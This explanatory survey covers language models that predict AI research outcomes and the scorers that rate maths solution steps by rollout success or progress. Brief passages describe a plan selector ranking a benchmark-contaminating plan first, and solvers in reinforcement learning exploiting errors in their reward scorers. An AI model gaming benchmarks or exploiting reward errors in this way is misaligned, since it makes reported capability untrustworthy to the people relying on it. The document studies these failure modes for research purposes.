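*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can predict the outcome of an AI experiment from a description of the method. The model receives a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and detailed descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. It then predicts which idea will perform better on more of the benchmarks.

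The researchers collected ideas and results from conference papers and used 6,000 pairs of ideas for training and 1,585 human-checked pairs for testing. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, because comparisons between papers can be misleading when their set-ups differ. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cut-off.

The system first searches for relevant earlier papers and summarises them. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the training pairs then makes the prediction. It is given each pair of ideas in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right winner both times. The system scored 77.0%, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with the same search but no fine-tuning.

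Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics. A majority vote of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic did better than the majority vote, for a total of 27 correct pairs (60.0%), but this figure is biased in the experts' favor because the researchers chose the best ones by their results on the same 45 pairs. The experts also did not have to give the same answer in both orders. The system may well be better than the experts, but 45 pairs are too few to show by how much.

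The training data also determine whose work the system predicts. Each result comes from a team that implemented the methods, tuned them and published the comparison, so the implied continuation policy is how a typical published team works. Such a team may have put more effort into its own method than into the rivals, and may not have published comparisons that its method lost. Another group that follows the same description may therefore get a different result.

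### Checks for superficial cues

New methods usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, so a model could score well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where it lost, and found little difference. A similar test showed a slight bias towards longer descriptions. Adding the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas did not noticeably lower accuracy.

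Wen and colleagues then had a language model compare ideas that the system had favoured with ideas it had rejected, and propose other features that might explain the preference. For each of 289 features, they split the test pairs by whether the winning idea had more of that feature. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when it did and 68.5% when it did not. The system seemed to favour complex and specialised ideas. This may not be a mere shortcut, since a complex idea that fails is harder to spot, but they say they cannot rule out that the system relies on spurious features.

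A further test used unpublished ideas, half from a language model and half from human experts. Other researchers had already implemented them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. One version scored 77.1% on the paper's own test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, and another scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. On benchmarks outside language processing, every version scored below 50%, though random guessing would score only 25% because answers must again be correct in both orders. Most versions also favoured recent ideas on the easiest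 pairs.

The model that scored 77.1% was right on about 71% of pairs with similar results and 85% of pairs with a wider gap. Its lower accuracy on similar pairs matters for shortlisting, because the best of many ideas are likely to have similar results. Mule and colleagues propose using their model for shortlisting but have not yet measured how well it does this.

### One action or a whole plan

WebDreamer commits only to the click it selects. If the follow-up it simulated doesn't exist on the real page, the agent sees this and does something else. But a preparatory click, such as sorting products by price, helps only if the agent uses its result later.

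A research plan can include both a preparatory step and a later step that uses its results. In an invented example, a plan first collects practice questions in the style of a benchmark and then trains a model on them. Collecting the questions without using them leaves the benchmark score at 60, training on existing data raises it to 62, and the complete plan raises it to 75. A scorer that predicts these results ranks the complete plan first, and the system selects both steps at once. No reward has to pass from the training step back to the collecting step, because the system doesn't choose the steps separately.

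The same selection process can just as easily favor cheating. If the collected questions include the benchmark's own test questions, the plan may lead to a score of 95 without making the model any more capable, and an accurate predictor of benchmark scores will rank that plan first. Blocking rewards between decisions does not help when a single decision contains the whole exploit, so the protection from a method like MONA depends on how much one step may include.

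Whole plans have two safeguards that separate actions lack. First, the generator must write both the preparation and the step that exploits it into the same draft. If one draft in ten includes the preparation, and one in ten of those goes on to exploit it, only one draft in a hundred contains both. Second, a reviewer can read the plan before anyone carries it out and see how its steps fit together. A reviewer who approves one click at a time may see nothing wrong with the preparation.

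Researchers often change the method in a selected plan when early results are disappointing, and the prediction then describes a project that nobody carried out. Revising can fix a bad plan, but it can also remove the later step that would have made earlier preparation worthwhile.

### Why the top-ranked plan tends to disappoint

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score favours plans that the predictor overestimates. Suppose a laboratory has one familiar plan that would score 70, which the predictor gets right, and nine unfamiliar plans that would each score 60. Each prediction for an unfamiliar plan is equally likely to be 15 points too low, correct or 15 points too high, so the errors average zero. The laboratory will choose an unfamiliar plan if at least one of them is predicted to score 75, and the chance of this is 1 − (2/3)⁹, or about 97%.

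| Number of unfamiliar plans | Chance that one of them wins | Average true score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 66.7 |
| 3 | 70% | 63.0 |
| 9 | 97% | 60.3 |

Adding more candidates makes the outcome worse here, even though the predictor has no general bias. Researchers call the overestimate of the winning plan's score the winner's curse, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that they measure it in different ways. When an unfamiliar plan wins, its predicted score of 75 is 15 points above its true score of 60 and 5 points above the best available plan's score of 70. The laboratory loses 10 points by choosing the unfamiliar plan instead of the best one.

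The winner's score can be too high even when selection helps. If true scores and prediction errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors are equally variable for all plans, the expected overestimate for the best of K plans is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ_K.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predicted scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the plans, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this formula for systems that repeatedly try several changes to themselves and keep the best one. It identifies the effect as the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

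If σ = 10 and h² = 0.5, then with ten plans κ is about 1.54, so the winner's predicted score is on average 15.4 points above the mean of all plans, while its true score is 7.7 points above. With 100 plans, the figures are 25.1 and 12.5. The larger pool yields a better plan, but its true score falls further short of the prediction. In the laboratory example, the larger pool did harm because only the weaker plans' scores contained errors.

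High accuracy on past cases does not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model whose average error on past data can be made as small as one likes. The model predicts that larger treatments always do better, so choosing by its predictions selects the largest, which is the rare case the model gets wrong. In reality, that treatment achieves nothing. A research predictor trained on published ideas may have the same problem with a plan unlike any of them. Xiao and colleagues report that their web simulator tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes. If it overrates some actions more than others, a bad action can rank first.

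WebDreamer's averaging reduces random errors, but not errors that all its simulations share. Its main protection is that it sees the real page after each action, so a bad prediction usually wastes only one click, though the harm can be greater if that click places an order. A research team that relies on a bad prediction may discover the error only after weeks of work.

Some research agents save time by using predictions to choose which candidates to run, then using the results of those runs to choose which to keep. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model picked the better of two machine-learning solutions 61.5% of the time. The paper's agent, which predicts first and then checks by running the code, converged six times faster than one that relied on execution alone.

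In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a complete machine-learning program will print when it runs, including its score. At each step, their agent wrote four programs and ran only the one with the best predicted score. Over 17 tasks, its final submissions reached an average leaderboard percentile of 50.2, compared with 45.4 for an agent without predictions. The gain of 4.8 points has a standard error of 3.3, so it may be due to chance. A variant of the agent skipped the real run when a prediction looked reliable, but still ran every program whose predicted score would be a new best, because an overestimate would do the most damage there.

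Ko and colleagues also tested a bonus for programs whose outcome was uncertain. In a separate comparison, the average percentile was 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 without it. The bonus gives a chance to good programs whose results the predictor underestimates, which might otherwise never run. It may also favor programs whose results are overestimated (the winner's curse), but running them soon reveals the error. If nobody will check the chosen plan, uncertainty is a reason to lower a plan's score instead.

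## Maths step scorers that estimate the chance of a correct final answer

A program can check the answer to a maths problem in a fraction of a second. This makes it easy to estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will lead to a correct answer. A language model finishes the solution several times, and the program counts the correct answers. Many scorers for mathematical reasoning learn from these counts, so their score for a step predicts how likely the whole solution is to end in a correct answer.

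### Two meanings of "process reward model"

An outcome reward model gives a complete solution one score, while a process reward model scores every step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some researchers use "process reward model" for a model that judges whether each step is correct, and others for one that estimates the chance that the solution so far will lead to the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, use the term only for models that judge correctness, and use "value model" for those that estimate the chance of success.

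Early correctness scorers learned from human labels. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the usual labelling rule: annotators find the first step with a significant error, then mark the steps before it as correct and the later ones as incorrect. A significant error, as defined by Uesato and colleagues (2022), is wrong reasoning or any step that the solver would have to revise before reaching the right answer. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the steps of solutions by GPT-4, and their dataset, PRM800K, became a standard source of human labels.

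Such labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, avoided the cost by changing what the score measures. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which a program can estimate without judging the step itself. This is an action value, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding a step a to a text s always produces the same longer text, s + a, so

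Q_π(s, a) = V_π(s + a) = the chance that solver π reaches the right answer from s + a.

The continuation policy π is whichever language model finishes the solutions. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on π, but this chance does.

Correctness alone can be a poor guide to the next step, because a true but unhelpful remark is as correct as the substitution that solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem about their own correctness scorers. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct propose eight candidates for each step and kept the one that their largest scorer rated highest. The resulting solutions were right 66.6% of the time on average over seven sets of problems, compared with 57.4% for a single attempt. But an outcome reward model that chose among eight complete solutions did about as well, at 66.5%. Zhang and colleagues comment that the highest-scoring step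 at each point may not lead to the right answer, and that value models suit step-by-step search better.

### From rollouts to labels

Researchers usually train a scorer of this second kind as follows:

1. Collect multi-step solutions to problems whose answers are known.
2. Cut a solution off after one of its steps, and have a solver write K continuations from there.
3. Count the continuations that end with the right answer. Call this number c.
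4. Label the step with c/K (a soft label), or with 1 if c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise (a hard label).
5. Train a network to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far.

The finished scorer can rank candidate next steps, or it can rank complete solutions once a program has combined each solution's step scores into one number. Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score as that number.

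For Math-Shepherd, two groups of smaller models each wrote up to 15 solutions per problem. Removing duplicates left about 440,000 solutions. LLemma-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, then completed each partial solution eight times. To test the scorer, Wang and colleagues had it choose among 256 solutions from a larger model, LLaMA2-70B. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, its choices were right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the figures were 93.2%, 91.8% and 88.0%.

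The hard labels agreed with human verdicts on 86% of 160 hand-checked GSM8K steps, with LLaMA2-70B as the solver and four continuations per step. This is encouraging, but GSM8K solutions are short and easy, so the solver has few chances to fail after a sound step.

One example in the Math-Shepherd paper suggests how a false step can get a high score. A Hungarian school exam asks about an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. If d is the difference between neighbouring terms, the first six terms add up to 108 + 15d. The solution that Math-Shepherd chose is printed with 108 + 30d instead. Unless this is a misprint, the step is wrong, yet it scored 0.85, and the solution goes on to the correct thirteenth term, −18. The slip need not affect the answer, because the two sums are equal when the seventh term, 18 + 6d, is zero. If both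 sums are off by the same amount, the solver still finds d = −3. A rival solution gave the six-term sum as 90 + 15d, which is also wrong. That step scored 0.53, and the solution ended with a wrong answer.

### A flawed step that outscores a sound one

Suppose that a system must choose between two candidate steps, and that the solver has continued each of them eight times. The first step contains a sign error, but the solver usually notices it later and reaches the right answer six times. The second is sound but leads to an awkward calculation, which the solver completes only twice. (These numbers are invented.)

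| Label | Flawed step | Sound step | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | Sound step |
| Soft rollout label | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/8 = 0.25 | Flawed step |
| Hard rollout label | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The flawed step triples this solver's chance of success, so it gets the higher soft label. Choosing it is better if all that matters is a right answer from this solver, but worse if a student will read the solution or developers will train another model to imitate it.

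Although these steps tie under hard labels, a scorer trained on many like them will still rank the flawed kind first, by a small margin. This is because, with eight continuations, at least one succeeds about 90% of the time if the solver's chance of success is 0.25, and almost always if it is 0.75.

Sampling more continuations makes a hard label more likely to pass a faulty step. If the solver recovers from an error one time in ten, the faulty step passes 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight and nearly always with 64. Wang and colleagues found that their hard labels became less accurate when they sampled more than four continuations, and they attributed this to flawed steps passing in this way. Soft labels improve with more continuations, but eight are too few to compare similar steps reliably. If two steps have true chances of 0.5 and 0.6 of leading to a correct answer,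 the worse one gets more right answers in eight continuations about a quarter of the time.

### Rollout labels against human and model-judged labels

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They labelled 860,000 solutions once using rollouts and again by having a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge every step. They also trained scorers on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and on the human labels in PRM800K.

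They then ran two tests. In the first, each scorer chose one of eight complete solutions to each problem, and the researchers counted how many of the chosen solutions had the right answer. The second, ProcessBench, measures whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero.

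| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests give almost opposite rankings. Human labels were the best for finding errors, even though that dataset was the smallest and drew only on MATH problems. The larger set of rollout labels was the best for choosing answers, but the differences on that test are small, and all four scorers did slightly worse than a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time.

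The cleanest comparison is between the two sets of labels for the Qwen solutions, because nothing else differs. With the judge's labels, the score was 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench and 0.6 points lower in answer selection. The comparison with human labels mixes several causes, because the problems and solutions were different too. ProcessBench also tests for correctness, which rollout labels are not meant to measure. It counts a low score for a sound but difficult step as a mistake, although the score may accurately forecast what the solver would do. Neither test shows how well the scorers predict the solver's chance of success partway through a solution.

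Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, including cases like the worked example above, where the solver can succeed after a flawed step, and cases where it never succeeds after a sound one. A scorer trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

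With the filter in place, hard labels did much better than soft ones. Zhang and colleagues say that a soft label of less than 1 on a correct step makes right and wrong steps harder to tell apart. They also tried hard labels that required more than one successful continuation out of eight, and the scorer did worse on both tests as the required number rose. A single success shows that the solver can still reach the answer, which is closer to a test of correctness than the success rate is.

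The final 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on filtered data with hard labels, reached 73.5 on ProcessBench. It chose right answers 67.6% of the time, 1.4 percentage points above the majority vote.

### What best-of-n tests miss

Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of language models' correct answers by hand and found that many came from flawed reasoning, and that the share was larger on harder problems. A test that counts only right answers gives full credit for choosing such a solution, but a scorer that strictly checks the steps may reject it and miss that credit.

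ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On these, the scorer trained on PRM800K found the first error 38.2% of the time, averaged over the four problem sets. The same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it 3.8% of the time. One would expect this from rollout labels, since most of these errors did not harm the answer.

Some process reward models behave like outcome reward models. For four of the public models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so a program that ranks solutions by their lowest score is often ranking them by the score given to the answer alone.

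How to combine the step scores also depends on what they measure. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, their product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. Success probabilities shouldn't be multiplied, because each one already takes the earlier steps into account. If one solution has success probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 after its three steps, and another has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the products are 0.30 and 0.32. Multiplication therefore favours the second solution, even though by the last step the first is certain to be right and the second is probably wrong.

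Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for scorers trained on rollouts, and report that it worked significantly better for several of them. But they found no advantage for Math-Shepherd's public 7-billion-parameter scorer, which got 64.1% with the last score, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum. They acknowledge that using the last score also gives up the original purpose of a process reward model, because the earlier step scores no longer affect the choice.

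### Success-probability scorers in 2026

Some newer work drops the language of correctness. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, define the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. They object to soft labels because a count of 12 successes in 16 continuations is only a sample, and a second batch might contain 10 or 14. Their scorer, BetaPRM, therefore predicts a range of plausible probabilities. It outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ, which together give the standard deviation

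σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.75, a concentration of 8 gives σ = 0.14, and a concentration of 80 gives σ = 0.05. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the observed counts, so the loss is large when the network is confident and wrong.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on maths problems with images. It ranked 16 solutions by average score, with a penalty for those with many uncertain steps, and chose the best. Across four base models, it gained 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary scorer trained on the same counts. Another version stopped sampling once the leading solution was reliably ahead, which cut the amount of generated text by up to a third. But σ describes uncertainty about the solver behind the training counts, so a different solver could do worse even when σ is small.

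Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tried to remove the solver's influence. They compared hard rollout labels from seven Qwen solvers with human labels from PRM800K. The rollout labels matched the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, and the largest solver's labels were no more accurate than the smallest's. This is well below Math-Shepherd's 86%, probably in part because the problems are harder.

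Xie and colleagues first use another language model to check each successful continuation for a place where the solver corrects the step being scored. If it finds one, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. In the worked example, the flawed step's score would fall from 6/8 to 0 if the solver had openly corrected the sign error in all six successful continuations. This check doesn't help when an error cancels out, as in the Hungarian problem, or when the solver usually fails to finish the solution from a sound step. For those cases, they train the scorer in rounds and, after each round, replace any label that differs strongly from the scorer's prediction.

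On ProcessBench, F1 rose from 30.4 with uncorrected labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the repeated training. In best-of-8 selection, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). The resulting scorer starts from rollouts but measures whether a step is correct, so it loses some information about which correct steps this solver can continue to a correct final answer.

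Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, don't use rollouts. They assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Their network estimates, for each point in a solution, the probability p_t that an error has already occurred. A weighted average, Σ w_t p_t, combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, giving most of the weight to the points where an error looks most likely. Training compares this prediction with whether the final answer is correct. Using only the largest p_t would match the assumption more closely, but when they tried it, the network learned to evaluate only the finished solution.

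Jia and colleagues trained a scorer on the Math-Shepherd solutions using final answers instead of rollout labels. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, this raised F1 on ProcessBench from 27.8 to 40.2. The scorer also chose slightly more right answers than the version trained on rollout labels, averaging 55.2% against 53.8% over three solvers and three numbers of candidates. So at least on this dataset, rollout labels had no advantage over final answers. The method's assumption fails when a solution reaches a right answer through wrong steps, and the method still performs worse than scorers trained on human labels.

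More reliable evidence about finished work can also improve rollout labels. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) scores computer programs one function at a time. It adjusts the noisy labels for unfinished programs until a scorer trained on those labels better predicts the test results of finished programs. On 131 programming problems, choosing among eight programs with this scorer solved 80.9%, compared with 79.4% for an outcome reward model, a difference of only two problems.

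### Value functions from ordinary reward models

Chatbot developers usually train reward models on pairs of complete replies, so that the preferred reply gets the higher score. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, shows that the same kind of model can learn to predict its own final score from an unfinished reply. His method adds two training penalties, one for the squared difference between the score partway through and the final score, and one for the squared difference between neighbouring scores. In both, the later score is a fixed target, so the penalties are lowest on average when the score partway through equals the expected final score given the text so far.

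The title overstates the case, because ordinary reward models don't have this property. When they scored only the first half of each of two replies, their rankings matched the labels 48% to 60% of the time, close to chance. With the added penalties, the range was 58% to 89%, and the larger models did best. Nikulkov also finds that the scores only approximate the expected final score. When trained on final answers to maths problems, the method scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best earlier method in his comparison that used no step labels.

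One of his examples shows how such a score differs from a judgment of correctness. A reply listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 should be, then continues correctly. The score drops sharply at the error and partly recovers as the later numbers appear. Under the annotators' rule, everything after the first error counts as incorrect, so no recovery is possible.

Nikulkov says that the score measures the expected result after continuation, not the quality of the text so far. This expectation depends on who writes the continuation. For a reward model trained on a fixed collection of replies, the continuation policy is the mixture of writers that produced those replies.

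### When the solver or the search changes

A rollout label is reliable only if the solver that wrote the continuations will finish the solution alone, in a single attempt. This condition fails as soon as output selection chooses more than one step. It also often fails because the scorer was trained on a different solver's continuations. The chess program's labels were too optimistic because they were based on Stockfish playing the remaining moves. Math-Shepherd's labels are too pessimistic when the scorer is used with LLaMA2-70B, because they are based on the weaker LLemma-7B finishing the solution. A sound but difficult step may then get a low score even though the larger model could finish the solution from there.

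Changing the solver can also reverse a ranking. The flawed step in the worked example scores 0.75 only because the solver corrects the sign error. With a solver that never rechecks its work, the step would score 0 and the sound step would rank higher. Wang and colleagues found that labels became much less accurate when the solver hadn't been trained on the questions whose solutions it was finishing.

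The evidence on how a change of solver affects finished scorers is mixed. Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for rollouts and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for the test solutions. With uncorrected labels, the scorer's choice among eight solutions was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a single attempt by the solver at its most probable answer. The change of solver, the small training set and general noise in the labels may all have contributed.

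Wang and colleagues tested a scorer before and after its solver changed. They trained Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd's step scores as the reward. Before this training, choosing answers with the scorer gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the scorer gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. The scorer's labels described the old solver, but a more general weakness on the new solver's output seems likely, because the outcome reward model also fell behind the vote, at 41.3%, and its labels don't depend on any continuation. The solver may also have learned to exploit errors in the scores, which can happen with correctness scorers too. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a scorer trained on human labels was quickly exploited in reinforcement learning, while their own, trained without any labels, held up better but not completely.

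We can calculate the effects of changing the search. Suppose that after opening A the solver has three steps left and gets each one right 60% of the time, while after opening B it has one step left and gets it right 30% of the time. Suppose also that no error can be repaired, and that the selector always picks a correct candidate if there is one.

| How the solver finishes | Opening A | Opening B |
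|---|---|---|
| One continuation, as in the rollouts | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Best of four complete continuations | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Best of four candidates at every step | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Drawing several complete continuations keeps B ahead of A, because an opening with a better chance in one attempt also has a better chance in four. Selecting at every step puts A ahead, because its difficulty is spread over three steps and each step gets four attempts. A scorer with perfect rollout values would still choose B.

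A majority vote can reverse the order too. Suppose one opening leads to the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise to many different wrong answers, while another leads to the right answer 45% of the time and otherwise always to the same wrong answer. The second opening has the higher rollout score, but a large vote will return the right answer from the first and the wrong answer from the second.

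Rollout scores also reward steps for their effect on later steps. This encourages good preparation, such as introducing a useful variable, but a step that merely guesses the answer can also score well if the guess is right and the solver then writes a justification around it. Because of such incentives, Farquhar and colleagues exclude rollout-based step rewards from MONA.

Developers can repeat the rollouts with the new solver, or with the search they will use. If that search selects among candidates at every step, each continuation requires generating several candidates per step and using a scorer to choose among them, so the labels take several times as much compute and depend on the scorer as well as the solver. Developers can also deliberately choose which solver to use for the rollouts, and score a step by how much it changes that solver's chance of success.

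## Step scorers that measure progress under another solver

A rollout label records the chance of success after a step. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead scored each step by how much it changes that chance, which is called the step's advantage. They measured the change with a separate solver, the prover, and trained networks called process advantage verifiers to predict it.

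### A good position or a good step

The difference matters in beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while a step in another partial solution raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks by action value ranks the first step higher, even though that step made success less likely. If the beam is too narrow to keep both solutions, the search discards the second.

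Setlur and colleagues therefore rank steps by a combined score,

Q_π(s, a) + α A_μ(s, a).

Here π is the base solver (the model to be improved), μ is the prover, and α sets the weight of progress. If the base solver is also the prover and α is 0.5, the steps in the example score 0.525 and 0.60, which reverses their order.

It isn't obvious that the order should be reversed. If the base solver will finish the solution in a single attempt, 0.55 is better than 0.50, regardless of how the solution got there. Setlur and colleagues defend the progress term as a way to explore. When the beam is limited, ranking by action value can fill it with continuations of one promising start, while the progress term helps keep other starts in the beam. They add that this problem disappears if the beam is unlimited.

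### What makes a useful prover

In reinforcement learning, using the base solver as its own prover adds almost nothing. The combined score becomes (1 + α)Q_π − αV_π, and V_π is the same for every step the solver could take from a given state. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected direction of training, so the update differs from the one with outcome rewards alone only in size. In beam search the subtraction matters, because the steps come from different states. When Setlur and colleagues tuned α with the base solver as its own prover, search improved for all three of their models.

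A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere, so no step changes its chance of success by much. A very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, even after a useless step. Best-of-K provers, which sample K solutions and keep a correct one if there is one, show both effects. Their chance of success follows the formula for repeated draws, 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ, with q for the base solver's chance. Take two candidate steps that leave the base solver with chances of 0.1 and 0.2:

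| Prover | Chance after the worse step | Chance after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base solver, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it clearly separates the steps that the base solver tends to write, without disagreeing too much with the base solver about which are better. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement from one small training update. With exact scores, α = 1 and learning rate η, the bound is proportional to

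η × the average over states of [ Var(A_μ) + E(A_μ A_π) ].

The variance and the expectation are over the base solver's possible next steps. Var(A_μ) measures how well the prover separates them, and E(A_μ A_π) is positive when the prover and the base solver tend to agree. (The proof's last lines print a minus sign before the second term, but the line above them and the explanation in the text both require a plus.)

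The proof does not establish the variance term, because an earlier line reverses the sign of a difference. Calculating the improvement directly for a small update gives

η × the average over states of [ Var(A_π) + E(A_μ A_π) ].

The prover now appears only in the agreement term. High variance in its scores is not enough to ensure that the base solver improves much. Suppose, in an extreme case, that the base solver chooses the right opening half the time but completes it only once in 1,000 attempts, while the prover always completes it. The prover's scores for a right and a wrong opening differ by 1, which gives a variance of 0.25. Yet one small update can hardly raise the base solver's success rate above its current 1 in 2,000.

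The practical advice mostly still holds after this correction. The agreement term grows as the prover's scores spread out, provided that they point in the same direction as the base solver's. When the base solver's chances of success are very low, the term is about K times as large with a best-of-K prover as it is when the base solver serves as its own prover.

Setlur and colleagues also tested the choice of prover on an artificial task, in which a small network had to write a sequence containing a hidden string of five numbers. The provers were programs with an adjustable strength, meaning how strongly they tended to continue the string correctly. The network first learned to imitate a program of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it then reached 100% accuracy after 350 training rounds, about ten times faster than with outcome rewards alone. Only provers with strengths between about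 8 and 15 helped.

### Results in search and reinforcement learning

For the main search experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH problems. They trained their scorers on more than 300,000 partial solutions per base solver, estimating each one's chance of success from 20 continuations. Each base solver's prover was its own best-of-4 version. During search, the program sampled three next steps for every partial solution in the beam, and it used an estimate of Q_π to choose the final answer.

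Beam search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than drawing the same number of complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the compute savings. According to its summary, the search needed 1.5 to 5 times less compute to match the outcome model's choice among 128 solutions, but according to the results section, it needed 10 times less for the two smaller models and 5 times less for the largest.

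These comparisons change both the search method and the scorer. Setlur and colleagues tested the progress term more directly by comparing it with beam search on action values alone, and they report an eightfold saving for the 9B model. The best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When they used the three models as provers for one another, the 9B model was the best prover for the 2B solver, and the 27B model was the best for the 9B solver. The 27B solver, however, gained more from the 9B prover than from itself.

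According to the appendix, the best-of-4 prover's chance of success is calculated from the base solver's by the formula above. It rises whenever the base solver's does, so the combined score ranks the continuations of any single partial solution exactly as Q_π does. The prover's effect on the search must therefore come from comparisons between different partial solutions.

Some of the gain may also come from correcting errors in the scorer. The combined score predicted the final result better than the estimated Q_π did, especially early in a solution. An exact Q_π would predict the result at least as well as any other score computed from the same text, so the estimates must have contained errors that the extra term partly offset.

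The reinforcement-learning experiments started from 2B and 9B models already fine-tuned on correct solutions. Training with progress scores raised accuracy by 11% for the 2B model and 15% for the 9B model, over 7% more than training with outcome rewards alone. Progress scores also needed five to six times fewer samples to reach the accuracy of outcome-only training. The original 2B model was the best prover for both solvers, even though both soon became stronger than it. Combined with search, the trained 2B solver also solved problems in 16 or 32 attempts that the original model had failed to solve in 256.

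### Summed progress and the final result

Let q₀ be the prover's chance of success before the solution begins, and q_h its chance after step h. The progress scores add up as follows:

(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (q_H − q_{H−1}) = q_H − q₀.

Every intermediate chance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the chance of success runs 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 1.0, the progress scores are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6, which total 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. When the solution is complete, the prover has nothing left to write, so q_H is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

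All solutions to one problem begin with the same q₀, so their summed progress ranks them exactly as the outcome does, no matter which prover supplies the intermediate chances. The prover only determines how the total is divided among the steps.

This is a case of potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can give every state a number, called its potential, and reward each step for the change in potential without changing which policies are optimal. Here the potential is the prover's chance of success. With R for the final result, adding α times the summed progress gives a total reward of

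R + α(R − q₀) = (1 + α)R − αq₀,

which is highest for the same solutions as R.

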